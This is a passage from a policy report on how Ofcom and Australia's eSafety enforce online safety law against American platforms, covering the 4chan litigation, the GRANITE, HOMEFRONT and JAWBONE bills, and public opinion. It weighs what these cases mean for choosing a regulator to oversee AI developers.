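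His other answer was that the companies could still defend themselves. He wrote that they had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". They had sued Ofcom to make it stop, which immunity prevents. They could instead wait until Ofcom asks an American court to collect a fine, then raise their constitutional objections as a defence. Immunity wouldn't block that defence, because Ofcom would have brought the case. The companies could also challenge Ofcom in Britain.

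A legal defence is less useful to a company that cannot wait to use it. Meanwhile, the fines remain outstanding, and the owners may reasonably wonder whether they can safely visit London. A company less willing to fight than 4chan might take down lawful posts or block British users just to end the uncertainty, and the matter would never reach an American court. The ruling does not address this problem. But most foreign regulation creates the same problem, and it is hard to see how courts could remove it without also letting companies sue foreign tax offices and aviation regulators.

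### Could Ofcom collect the fine in America?

In remarks quoted by Byrne, Contreras added that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, because the companies say they have nothing abroad. Contreras said that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and cited a 1995 case in which a court refused to enforce a British judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. Even if a foreign judgment is compatible with the Constitution, American courts "are not necessarily required" to enforce it when it is penal, meaning that it punishes someone on behalf of a state.

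Byrne represents 4chan, so his reading comes from one side of the case. He says the remarks made it "awfully clear" that Ofcom can expect a "very chilly reception", and that the case is over for all practical purposes. The opinion is more cautious. The remarks were not needed to decide the case, so they do not bind any later court, and Byrne acknowledges that neither side had argued the issue of penal judgments. On the Constitution, Contreras wrote only that courts would decline to enforce such a judgment "if indeed Plaintiffs are correct in their constitutional claims", a condition that Byrne asserts is met.

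They may be right about only part of the fine. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on many pornography sites. Ofcom's largest penalty against 4chan, £450,000, is for not having age checks for pornography. The Texas and British laws differ in scope, and 4chan hosts much besides pornography, so the ruling does not settle whether the First Amendment protects 4chan from this penalty. But it makes that defence less certain than Byrne suggests.

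The point about penal judgments looks stronger. Ofcom's fines punish companies for breaking a public duty, and the money goes to the British Treasury, so they closely fit the ordinary meaning of a penalty. Byrne is therefore probably right that Ofcom could not collect in America, though the reason may have little to do with free speech. A fine on an AI developer for hiding a dangerous test result would meet the same obstacle, whichever British agency imposed it.

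### Who has paid

On 6 October 2026 Ofcom's head of online safety, Oliver Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two of the providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

A House of Commons committee questioned Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, about this on 20 October. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the political website Guido Fawkes, which reported that she conceded two fines had been paid and nine had not, four of the sites had geo-blocked Britain, and three were still running unchanged. (Guido Fawkes wrote of eleven fines, but Griffiths's letter makes it almost certain that the eleven were providers.) Dawes also told the committee that if foreign courts "try and get in our way", Ofcom would at some point have to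 accept that it would not recover the money.

Byrne and Guido Fawkes both call this an admission of defeat. That seems fair as a description of debt collection, but it fits the purpose of the fines less well, because Ofcom wants sites to change what they offer British users more than it wants the money. By the count attributed to Dawes, only three of the eleven had carried on exactly as before. In September Ofcom (2026) fined one pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and reported that the site had now introduced the checks.

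Whether a geo-block counts as a success depends on what one thinks the Act is for. Ofcom has protected British children from a site they can no longer open without a VPN, but British adults have also lost access to its lawful posts. For critics who worry about over-removal, blocking a whole forum in Britain is worse than deleting a few doubtful threads.

How Ofcom collects a debt depends on where the company keeps its assets. Griffiths describes the process as relatively straightforward when the company has assets in Britain, as the biggest technology companies typically do. Ofcom gets a judgment from a British court and sends in bailiffs. If the company has nothing in Britain, Ofcom often has to work with foreign police and private specialists to find out who owns the site and what assets they have. Some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where company registers contain very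 little information. Even when Ofcom finds the owners, a foreign court still has to recognise the British judgment.

Ofcom's fallback is to ask a British court for "business disruption measures", orders that can cut off a site's income from Britain or block the site there. They need no help from abroad because they apply to companies in Britain, such as internet providers. But at present Ofcom can seek one only while a site is still breaching its duties. Once the site geo-blocks Britain or brings in age checks, Ofcom can't seek an order, even if the site never pays what it owes.

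Griffiths asked the Lords committee to consider changing this. He suggested letting Ofcom seek an order over an unpaid fine alone, or against a site that has geo-blocked Britain but could easily return. He also suggested lowering the threshold for urgent orders, so that Ofcom would only have to suspect a breach and show that delay risked serious harm. It now has to show that a breach is likely.

Critics of the Act have good reason to scrutinize that last proposal. It would let Ofcom have a website blocked on suspicion of breaking the law, and a mistake would cut off many lawful posts at once. A judge would still have to approve the order, which is a substantial safeguard. But Griffiths also raised the possibility of a new power for Ofcom to order urgent interim steps itself, and he accepted that this would need limits. Byrne says that Parliament explicitly rejected early blocking powers when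 it passed the Act, and that people could easily use VPNs to get around them.

There is more agreement about blocking itself than one would expect. Byrne calls it censorship of the British people, but he also writes that Britain "has the sovereign right to do that" and that 4chan is willing to accept a British block. He denies that 4chan has any duty to help. Kennett reached a similar conclusion in the Wakeley case, that a country can decide what people see within its borders but has difficulty going further when it needs the cooperation of a foreign company or court.

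The payment record is a poor guide to how most companies respond. Griffiths explains that Ofcom's early cases concentrated on small services that posed specific risks, and the vast majority of those are overseas. These companies are the least likely to pay. Byrne claims that Ofcom has sent demands to around 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. If he is roughly right, open defiance is rare. Some of the others presumably complied because they accept the rules, and some because the letter mentioned prison and they didn't want to take the risk.

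### The large platforms

The big companies instead sue Ofcom in London, and mostly comply in the meantime. X says the Act threatens free speech, and Ofcom has investigated its chatbot, Grok, but X still sends Ofcom quarterly reports. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, named X as an early example of a company that had changed its behaviour, according to the transcript in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He added that Meta was engaging with the regulator "despite suing us three times". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his answer gave the MPs no details of what X had changed.

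One of these lawsuits produced the most useful ruling so far on the power to demand information. In February 2026 Ofcom sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X asking for six kinds of data, including the numbers of users, posts each company had removed or made less visible, people who had seen harmful content, and British users who had appealed against moderation decisions. The companies asked the High Court to quash the notices but lost on 30 October.

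The Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) records that none of the companies disputed that Ofcom's power to issue such notices extended to companies like them. They objected to how Ofcom had used it. The Act has a separate system under which platforms publish transparency reports. That system covers less than Ofcom was asking for and could not have started before June 2026. The companies said Ofcom had used its general power to get round those limits.

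The judges accepted the principle behind this argument, that a public body may not use a broad power to escape the safeguards on a narrower one, but thought it did not apply here. Transparency reports exist to inform the public, whereas Ofcom wanted this information for its own work and might not be allowed to publish it. The judges refused permission for the argument because they considered it too weak to deserve a full hearing.

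In Australia, Celine Baumgarten's case depended on a similar complaint, that eSafety had taken an easier route to avoid a legal threshold, and the court there agreed. The outcomes probably differed because the Australian Parliament had set a threshold for removing a post, which is what eSafety wanted, while the British Parliament had given Ofcom a power to require any information it needs for its online safety work.

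TikTok also accused Ofcom of "working in reverse", claiming that it had wanted an in-house database since late 2024 and then looked for a legal justification. The court asked whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that Ofcom had closed its mind in advance. It found that Ofcom may well have been keen to have the data. But Ofcom had consulted before it issued the notices, and a regulator may lawfully start with a strong leaning if it is still willing to listen.

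Finally, X complained that the notice was "the most burdensome information request X has received from any regulator" and would cost millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The court rejected the argument that the demands were disproportionate. Meta said it was disappointed and repeated that the requests went beyond what was necessary. TikTok said it was considering the judgment.

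The debate about over-removal has lacked evidence such as counts of removed posts and appeals. X has warned that the Act causes the deletion of lawful posts, so it is a little awkward that X went to court to withhold figures that might confirm this. Providing the figures may still be a real burden for X.

Meta's remaining cases could matter more. The company disputes how Ofcom calculates fees and potential fines, and how it has classified WhatsApp. The fines case may be the bigger one because the maximum fine is a share of global turnover, so the method for calculating turnover largely determines how large a fine Ofcom can threaten. Ofcom opened its first formal investigation of Meta under the Act in October 2026, so the outcome may soon have practical consequences.

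Cheshire told the MPs that Ofcom's head of legal had been in court that week as "one of two against 50 lawyers" from the three companies. He meant this as a sign that the companies take Ofcom seriously. But any agency that plans to regulate companies of this size, on speech or anything else, could be similarly outnumbered.

### Assets, customers and AI developers

Meta and 4chan are both American, and the British Act covers both. They respond to it differently mainly because Meta has staff, revenue and property in Britain that it would lose by leaving. The leading American AI developers are in a similar position to Meta, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London and sell to British businesses. A British court could collect a fine from them without American cooperation. If they objected to a demand for test results, they would probably do so through lawyers in London, as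 Meta did.

A developer with no British office that puts its model online for anyone to download would be more like 4chan. A British agency could fine it but would have great difficulty collecting. Giving the work to a new agency with no role in online speech would not help, because that agency would have the same trouble finding assets and persuading foreign courts. The new agency would also have the same immunity from lawsuits under current American law.

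Geo-blocking does much less for an AI overseer than it does for Ofcom. When Kiwi Farms blocks British users, Ofcom gets most of what it wants, because the harm it worries about comes from British people using the site. But if a developer withdraws a dangerous model from Britain, someone in another country can still use it to attack a British hospital's computers. To prevent that, the overseer would need the developer to fix or halt the model everywhere. Ordering this would raise the same objection Kennett made over 65 posts, that one country's regulator was deciding what the rest of the world could use.

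## How American officials and legislators have responded

Judge Contreras told 4chan that Congress could change the rules on immunity. By then, House members had introduced two bills to do so. For more than a year before that, American officials and legislators had tried public criticism, demands for testimony, visa bans and trade threats. These measures have hardly changed what Ofcom and eSafety do. They still matter to the choice of an AI overseer, because an agency in Britain or Australia might need the US government's help, or at least its tolerance.

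### Public criticism

State Department officials raised concerns about the Online Safety Act with Ofcom at a meeting in March 2025. That August, the department's annual human rights report accused Britain of serious restrictions on free expression.

Sarah Rogers, the Under Secretary of State for Public Diplomacy, has gone furthest. Late in 2025 she told GB News, a British broadcaster, that Washington was preparing a federal GRANITE Act to protect Americans from foreign censorship orders, according to Reason (2026). Her main complaint about Ofcom is that it applies British law to American sites on American soil. 4chan's servers are in the United States, but her complaint leaves out that the site used its British audience to sell advertising.

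WORLD's *U.S. criticizes Australia’s proposed digital safety legislation* (2026) reported that the United States criticised Australia's draft Digital Duty of Care Bill in September 2026. Ambassador Brat warned later, when the bill was about to pass, that its definitions of harm were vague. The Australian government made concessions, dropping the minister's power to classify new harms and exempting religious organisations. But Australian churches and civil liberties groups had objected too, so it is hard to say how much US criticism influenced these changes. Parliament also raised the maximum fine, despite the concessions elsewhere in the bill.

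### Demands from the House Judiciary Committee

Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, accused British regulators in July 2025 of threatening to censor the American companies Reddit and Rumble. In November he wrote to Julie Inman Grant, called her a zealot for global takedowns, and asked her to give the committee an interview about Australia's law and American speech.

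The committee could only request the Commissioner's attendance. It can subpoena people in the United States, but it has no practical way to make an Australian official in Sydney attend. The letter did not weaken her position at home. A year later she was still Commissioner and defending a bill that widened her powers, which Parliament then passed.

Jordan has far more power over American companies. In February 2025 his committee subpoenaed several of the largest technology firms for their correspondence with foreign governments about content. *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street, cites a later committee report on more than 100 closed-door meetings at which European regulators pressed platforms to change their global rules. That report was about the European Commission, but the committee could investigate any regulator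 this way. An AI overseer that emails an American developer about a dangerous test result should assume Congress might obtain the email.

In February 2026, Jordan said of the Commission that "all options remain on the table" (Brussels Signal, *US mulls visa bans and stripping immunity from EU officials*, 2026). The previous December, Jeff Van Drew, another member of his committee, introduced a resolution calling on the House to express disapproval of the British Act (Byrne, *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act*, 2026). Such a resolution would not affect Ofcom's legal powers.

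### Visa restrictions

On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans, none of whom worked for Ofcom or eSafety. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor American views. The best known was Thierry Breton, who had championed the EU's Digital Services Act as a European commissioner. The other four were campaigners and researchers: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse.

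The legal basis is an immigration law that lets the government exclude or deport a foreigner whose presence could seriously harm American foreign policy. The law normally protects people from exclusion over statements that would be lawful in America, but the Secretary of State can override that protection by personally deciding that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake.

The restrictions mainly stop the four who live in Europe from visiting the United States. Ahmed is British but is a permanent resident of the United States, so he faced detention and deportation. He sued, and Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the case on 8 September 2026 without deciding whether the government had violated his constitutional rights. *We will not be silenced* (Sarah K, 2026), a statement from Ahmed's own organisation, quotes Preska as saying that he "very well may have valid causes of action". But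 she concluded that a recent appeal ruling prevented her from hearing them. The organisation then asked her to extend the order protecting him from detention.

The No Censors on Our Shores Act (H.R. 1071), a bill before the House, would similarly make foreign officials who censor Americans inadmissible to the United States and deportable from it. Its sponsor says the bill would put such officials "on notice", according to *Issa, GOP Colleagues Announce No Censors on Our Shores Act*, from Rep. Issa's office. On 9 April 2026, the bill joined the list of those awaiting a vote of the whole House, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

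This bill gives a practical reason not to assign AI work to a content regulator, because it penalizes individual officials. If an Ofcom inspector had once fined an American forum, American border officers could turn her back when she traveled to California to examine a model. An inspector from a new agency would probably have no such history, unless she had come from Ofcom.

### Trade pressure

Online safety became part of the trade dispute with Britain. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, President Trump told his trade officials to investigate whether British or EU rules pushed American companies towards censorship. The memorandum was mostly about digital taxes and fines, and cited Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

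British ministers said the Online Safety Act was not up for negotiation, and the trade terms the two governments published in May 2025 did not change it. In December the United States paused a separate technology agreement with Britain, reportedly over British digital rules and food standards. Britain's digital services tax, which takes money directly from American companies, was probably a bigger grievance than online safety.

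There is less evidence for Australia. American trade complaints there have mostly concerned payments to news publishers, streaming rules and medicine prices. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory, a threat broad enough to include Australia. But Brat's objection to the duty of care concerned lawful speech, not market access. Private pressure is still possible, but if there was any, it did not stop Australia from passing the law.

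### The GRANITE Act

People disagree about what the GRANITE Act would do partly because several bills share the name. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, published the first draft in *The GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2025) soon after Ofcom fined his client. He then co-wrote a version for Wyoming, whose lower house passed it 46 to 12 in February 2026 before it stalled in the state senate. Brussels Signal described GRANITE that month as "recently approved" American legislation, although no one introduced a federal bill until six months later.

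The Wyoming version offered damages of at least $1 million, or the amount of the fine a regulator had threatened if that was larger. Byrne calculates that under a federal law with this formula, four emailed demands could have cost Ofcom its whole annual online safety budget of £72 million.

The federal GRANITE Act (H.R. 10174) is much milder. Representative Michael Rulli, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on 27 August 2026, and the Senate version is S. 5478. Byrne (2026), in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act*, quotes its main clauses. A foreign law can count as a "foreign censorship law" in any of three ways:

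- Its main purpose or a substantial effect is to restrict or penalise expression.
- It targets expression because of the content, the viewpoint or the identity of the speaker.
- It compels disclosure that would reasonably chill expression.

The law must also conflict with the First Amendment "if recognized in the United States". American federal and state courts could not enforce a judgment, fine, order or demand based on such a law.

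The disclosure clause matters because it could cover an information notice, the power an AI overseer would most want. Byrne goes further and argues that the definition of expression would include AI development, though that depends on whether overseeing a model restricts speech.

The bill's definition also leaves unclear whether a judge should test the whole Online Safety Act against the First Amendment or only the provision behind a particular Ofcom fine. Some of the Act's requirements, such as age checks for pornography, resemble American laws that the Supreme Court has allowed. If the judge tested each provision separately, most of what 4chan owes might fall outside the bill.

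The bill would add an exception to the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act for lawsuits brought under its new provisions. Ofcom and eSafety would lose their immunity only in those lawsuits. An American company could sue as soon as a regulator "served or purportedly served" a demand on it, which Byrne reads as including demands sent by email.

The only remedy the text provides is a declaration that the demand is unenforceable in the United States. A company that won could not collect damages or seize British or Australian property, and the judge could not order Ofcom to drop its case in Britain.

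The bill would therefore have let 4chan's lawsuit proceed, but only to obtain a ruling that American courts would not collect the fine. Contreras already thought Ofcom would have trouble collecting it. The benefit to 4chan would be getting an answer now instead of waiting for Ofcom to come to an American court. Byrne also expects the prospect of expensive and embarrassing litigation to deter regulators from sending demands. He may be right about small agencies, but Ofcom kept fining 4chan while defending an American lawsuit.

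The bill would do little for a company with property abroad. *GRANITE ACT* (Alexandersson 2026), written for a Swedish internet freedom site, points out that the bill would not protect the European subsidiaries of American platforms. Byrne agrees that global companies would have to consider giving up their property in Britain or Europe to benefit fully. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unlikely to close their London offices to get that benefit.

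For choosing an AI overseer, the definition's most useful feature is that it depends on the law an agency enforces, not on which agency enforces it. If Parliament gave Ofcom a separate AI statute that did not restrict speech, Ofcom's record on social media would not bring its AI demands under the bill. The bill would also apply to a new agency if its statute met the definition.

### The HOMEFRONT Act

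Representative Warren Davidson, another Ohio Republican, introduced the HOMEFRONT Act (H.R. 10309) on 8 September 2026. It has the same aim as GRANITE but harsher remedies. It covers foreign laws that impose liability for conduct the First Amendment would protect in America, and lists online safety and hate speech rules as examples.

| | GRANITE | HOMEFRONT |
|---|---|---|
| **Orders covered** | Judgments, fines, orders and demands from a foreign court or state | Similar measures "issued by a foreign court" |
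| **When an American can sue** | When a demand arrives | When an order is "entered" |
| **Immunity** | A new exception for these lawsuits | The whole immunity statute set aside for these lawsuits |
| **Remedy** | A declaration | A declaration, an injunction, lawyers' fees and $25,000 |
| **Help from American officials** | No express ban | Banned for protected conduct |
| **Extradition** | No express ban | Banned for protected conduct |

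The words "issued by a foreign court" could be a serious flaw in HOMEFRONT, because neither Ofcom nor eSafety is a court. On a strict reading, 4chan could not use the bill against Ofcom's fines until a British court had turned them into a judgment. Byrne, who supports both bills, calls this a minor drafting problem and proposes adding "or a foreign state". Rep. Davidson's office (2026) says the bill would let Americans sue foreign regulators, so Davidson clearly meant to include them.

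The ban on official help could matter more than the $25,000. No federal, state or local official could help a foreign government investigate an American under a censorship law for conduct the First Amendment would protect. In many of Ofcom's cases, American officials could no longer help find out who owns a site.

Davidson's office supports the bill by citing Ofcom's count, released in April 2026, of 197 information notices sent to businesses with American addresses. The office says almost all of these businesses "quietly complied". Ofcom's count does not show how the recipients responded, and some may have blocked British users or ignored the notice.

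Both bills went to the House Judiciary Committee on the day their sponsors introduced them. FastDemocracy's *HR 10309* (2026) lists no later action on HOMEFRONT. GRANITE was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, when Inserra (2026) argued for it at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The GRANITE Act*. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

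### The JAWBONE Act

The JAWBONE Act (S. 4749) would let people sue US federal agencies and employees who coerce social media companies, broadcasters or AI providers into suppressing lawful speech. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it on 11 June 2026 with Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon.

Jawboning can already violate the First Amendment, but it is difficult to prove. The bill's sponsors explain in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The JAWBONE Act* (2026) that a plaintiff now has to show that government pressure caused the removal, and companies are reluctant to accuse the government. Courts can only order the conduct to stop, so they can do little once the official has left office. The bill would also cover unsuccessful attempts and allow plaintiffs to recover money.

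To decide whether a message was coercive, a court would consider its tone, any mention of bad consequences, and whether the official had regulatory power over the company. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) adds that the government would have to prove that an exception applied, such as one for law enforcement. Believing the speech was unprotected would not be a defense. Agencies would also have to submit their communications with these companies to a portal, and the public could read a summary of each one.

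eSafety's alert about Celine Baumgarten's post would probably have looked coercive by this test. It came from a regulator, through X's portal for legal requests, and cited a statute. Instagram's refusal to act on a similar alert would not have mattered, because an attempt is enough. Baumgarten could also have found the request in a public record, whereas in reality she learned of it from X.

The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September, with three Democrats (Brian Schatz, Edward Markey and Jacky Rosen) joining the Republicans. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports that most of the argument was about AI. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the bill exempts the enforcement of federal law, but there are no federal standards for AI. She said an Energy Department employee who asked a company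 to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium "could be sued", because the request would not be enforcing any law.

Cruz disagreed with her reading but promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI. The committee voted 15 to 13 to reject her amendment, which would have removed AI providers from the part of the bill about communications. Judging by that count, the three Democrats who voted for the bill also seem to have wanted her changes.

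Cantwell's example is probably less alarming than she made it sound, because a polite request with no threat might not count as coercion, and the bill protects only lawful speech. But officials who fear a lawsuit may avoid making even polite requests. The employee in her example has never regulated social media and works for the American government, so even a new domestic AI agency could face some of the suspicion that Ofcom and eSafety attract.

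### Is the American objection consistent?

One objection to these responses is that the same administration pressures speech at home. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened the licences of stations that aired Jimmy Kimmel's show over comments Kimmel made after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Two large broadcasters temporarily stopped airing the show.

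The visa restrictions are open to the same criticism. Preska wrote that the Secretary of State had, "without a hint of irony", found it necessary to protect freedom of expression by making Ahmed deportable for his advocacy.

*Jim jordan stories*, by Masnick and Beadon on the technology site Techdirt, argues more broadly that right-wing activists relabelled ordinary internet safety work as censorship. It cites an investigation that found the resulting "war on censorship" had helped to dismantle government agencies and justify travel bans. Masnick has long opposed efforts to ban disinformation, so he is not simply defending regulators.

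Officials could answer that no foreigner has a right to enter the United States, and that excluding someone who campaigns for censorship protects Americans' speech. This argument does not excuse Carr, and it works better for Breton, who lives in Europe, than for Ahmed, who lives in America, where the First Amendment generally protects his advocacy.

An accuser's hypocrisy does not clear the agency being accused. Australian judges found that eSafety had used an informal request to get around a legal threshold, and that finding is just as damaging whatever Carr said about Kimmel.

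Many of the critics apply the same standard at home. Cruz criticised Carr over the threat to Kimmel's show and then wrote the JAWBONE Act with Ron Wyden, a Democrat. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, endorsed the bill. The Knight Institute said in *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) that officials must remain free to persuade companies and enforce the law, but cannot use threats to suppress protected speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposes the British Act, has also drawn attention to pressure from American officials, including in McKinney's *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure* (2026), written when Cruz and Wyden introduced JAWBONE.

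Support for the bills against foreign regulators is less evenly spread. Cato and R Street are independent of the administration, though both generally favour less regulation. R Street praises GRANITE for leaving out damages, which it thinks would encourage opportunistic lawsuits, but it still doubts that private lawsuits are the ideal tool. NetChoice, which backs all three bills, is a trade group for technology companies and has an interest in weaker foreign regulators.

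These critics would probably disagree about an AI overseer. The Knight Institute objects to coercion over protected speech, so it might accept an agency that tested models for dangerous abilities and had no power over lawful expression. NetChoice might well oppose that agency too, since its members could still face expensive demands for information.

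## What legitimacy is, and whose acceptance an AI overseer needs

How much American hostility should count against Ofcom or eSafety depends on what an AI overseer would need from the people who are hostile. Critics often say that such an agency lacks legitimacy, which can mean two things. Normative legitimacy is an agency's right to be obeyed. Whether an agency has that right is a moral question that no poll can settle. Sociological legitimacy is a particular audience's belief that the agency has that right, which one can learn only by asking the audience or watching how it behaves. Both differ from legal authority, which is the power that a valid law gives an agency.

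For example, Ofcom had legal authority to fine 4chan because British law gives it that power. But 4chan denies that Ofcom has any right to fine it and refuses to pay the fines, so Ofcom has no sociological legitimacy with 4chan. Whether 4chan ought to pay is a separate question from both.

An agency can also be accepted without legal authority. Black's 2008 article *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* gives the example of the Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies timber. Some forestry companies accept it as a regulator although no statute requires them to. Black describes three reasons for accepting a regulator: it serves one's interests, it seems morally right, or one can't imagine things being otherwise. Acceptance based on interests is the least durable, so companies that obey Ofcom only to protect their British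 revenue may not keep accepting it.

### Elections, results and fair procedure

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished two sources of normative legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation in choosing their government and laws, and output legitimacy comes from results that serve them. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2012) added "throughput", the quality of the process between participation and results, which she judges by whether it is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

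Both agencies have strong input legitimacy, because elected parliaments wrote their powers and can take them away. But the lawmaking was sometimes hurried. Australia's Parliament passed the under-16 law after giving the public 24 hours for submissions, according to Information Age's *Government sat on age assurance research for six months*. Britain's consultation on similar restrictions received around 116,000 responses, the second most for any government consultation in the country's history, according to Nation.Cymru's *Less trust in Government to decide appropriate platforms for children*. Politicians deserve the blame and the credit for these consultations, but the regulators have to enforce any rules that result.

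Parliaments also scrutinise both agencies afterwards. Ofcom's leaders answered questions from Lords and Commons committees this autumn, and eSafety appears before senators at budget hearings. eSafety's *Senate Estimates opening address* at one hearing noted that the government had brought the formal review of Australia's Online Safety Act forward by a year, to 2024.

The record on procedure is more mixed. The High Court has ruled for Ofcom over its information notices, while a tribunal and a court have both ruled against eSafety. Those losses are evidence that eSafety made mistakes, but also that independent bodies can correct them. Ordinary users have less protection. Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026) explains that Ofcom can resolve individual complaints about television and radio, but not about online safety. Someone who thinks a platform deleted a lawful post because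 of the Act can't ask Ofcom to rule on it.

Ofcom has also published less than some people want, releasing platforms' ratings of their own risks only in aggregate. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up after the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, points out that no social media platform rated itself high-risk to children for content about suicide, self-harm and depression. The charity reports in its *Online safety consultation* (2026) that it asked 12 large social media and gaming platforms to disclose their ratings voluntarily, and none agreed. An AI overseer that collected developers' own risk assessments would soon face the same argument about how much to publish.

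Schmidt warns that oppressive or biased practices cast doubt on input and output as well as on the process. eSafety bypassed the threshold Parliament set when it sent its informal alert about Celine Baumgarten's post, so it could no longer fully rely on Parliament's approval.

There is still little evidence about results. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) evaluates the under-16 rule three months after it began but does not assess whether any platform complied. eSafety says it is too early to judge whether the policy has achieved its aims, and plans to publish more findings until 2028. A poll published in April found that three in five Australians aged 12 to 15 still had access to at least one account that the law should have restricted. In Britain, Ofcom describes age checks on an "unprecedented scale" in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) but concedes that "the job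 is not done". Scale here means the number of checks, which is easier to measure than the harm they prevent.

De Jongh and Theuns (2017) argue in *Democratic legitimacy, desirability and deficit in EU governance* that strong performance makes an institution desirable without making it democratically legitimate. Even if good results do confer legitimacy, an AI overseer would probably struggle to earn it that way, because its greatest success would be preventing a disaster, which is hard to demonstrate. It would have to rely more on fair procedure, where eSafety's record is weakest.

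### What the public wants and whom it trusts

Far more British people support online age checks than think they work. In spring 2026, about eight months after the child-safety rules took effect, 75% told YouGov that they supported age checks for sites that may carry pornographic or potentially harmful material. Support had been 80% just before the rules began and 69% just after. Critics had accused YouGov of slanting its questions, so it tested other wordings. A version stating that all visitors would have to verify their age got slightly more support, 79%. But only about three in ten people thought the checks would be effective at keeping under-18s away from pornography.

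Ipsos' *Britons back Online Safety Act’s age checks, but are sceptical of effectiveness* reports a survey of 2,196 people aged 16 and over, conducted on 1–5 August 2025. It found that 69% supported age checks on platforms that may host harmful content, and 58% said the Act would lead to government censorship of online content. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27% of the sample supported the checks and also expected censorship, so people can expect censorship without wanting the rules gone. Some of them may think the checks justify a little censorship, or may have had different parts of the Act in mind.

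Support for banning under-16s from social media depends a lot on what pollsters ask. Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s, though support softens* (2026) found that 69% of 1,082 adults in June 2026 supported a ban enforced with age-verification tools. Support fell to 50% if everyone in Britain had to upload an ID or credit card. In a YouGov poll of more than 2,000 adults that month for the Institute for Public Policy Research, only 44% supported a ban, probably because another 39% chose tighter regulation instead.

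None of this measures confidence in Ofcom, though the June poll for the Institute comes closer. In that poll, 49% trusted an independent regulator to decide which platforms are appropriate for children, and only 15% trusted ministers. That is encouraging for independent agencies in general, but it doesn't show how people rate Ofcom.

In January 2026, Savanta surveyed 2,048 adults for the Molly Rose Foundation, which campaigns for a stronger Online Safety Act. The charity reports that 60% of parents thought Ofcom had not performed well on children's safety. Hand's *Three quarters of Brits back tougher online safety laws* gives a similar figure for everyone surveyed. Since 73% of adults also wanted new legislation to strengthen regulation, most of the dissatisfied probably think Ofcom is too weak. Among people who voted for Reform UK in 2024, 65% wanted a new law, although the party has promised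 to repeal the existing one.

Australian opinion looks similar at first. Monash University's *4 in 5 Australian adults support social media ban for kids*, published as the under-16 ban took effect in December 2025, found that 79% of 1,598 adults supported it. Another survey that month, Pureprofile's *Australians affected by the under-16 social media ban support it* (2025), found 73% in favour and 74% doubtful that it would work. By mid-January, 59% of the 1,070 adults YouGov surveyed thought the ban had been effective so far. YouGov also found that 63% trusted the Australian government to act in children's best interests, while 35% trusted technology platforms to do so. That question was about the government, so it is weak evidence of trust in the Commissioner.

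Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that roughly two-thirds of Australians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. In Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report* (2026), which is campaign research, 69% of respondents chose strict rules over minimal ones. Only 9% had heard of Australia's AI Safety Institute. A new or little-known body may start without enemies, but few people would notice if a government weakened it.

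The American public supports these policies more than American officials do. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 9,750 adults conducted between 26 May and 1 June. In it, 56% supported an under-16 ban and 21% opposed it, with slightly more support among Republicans than Democrats, and 78% supported requiring people to verify their age before using social media.

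Americans are more divided about restricting speech itself. Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025) reports that 51% of 5,123 adults surveyed in early 2025 wanted the government to restrict false information online, even if that limited freedom of information to some extent. Support was 58% among Democrats and 43% among Republicans, and overall support had fallen from 55% in 2023.

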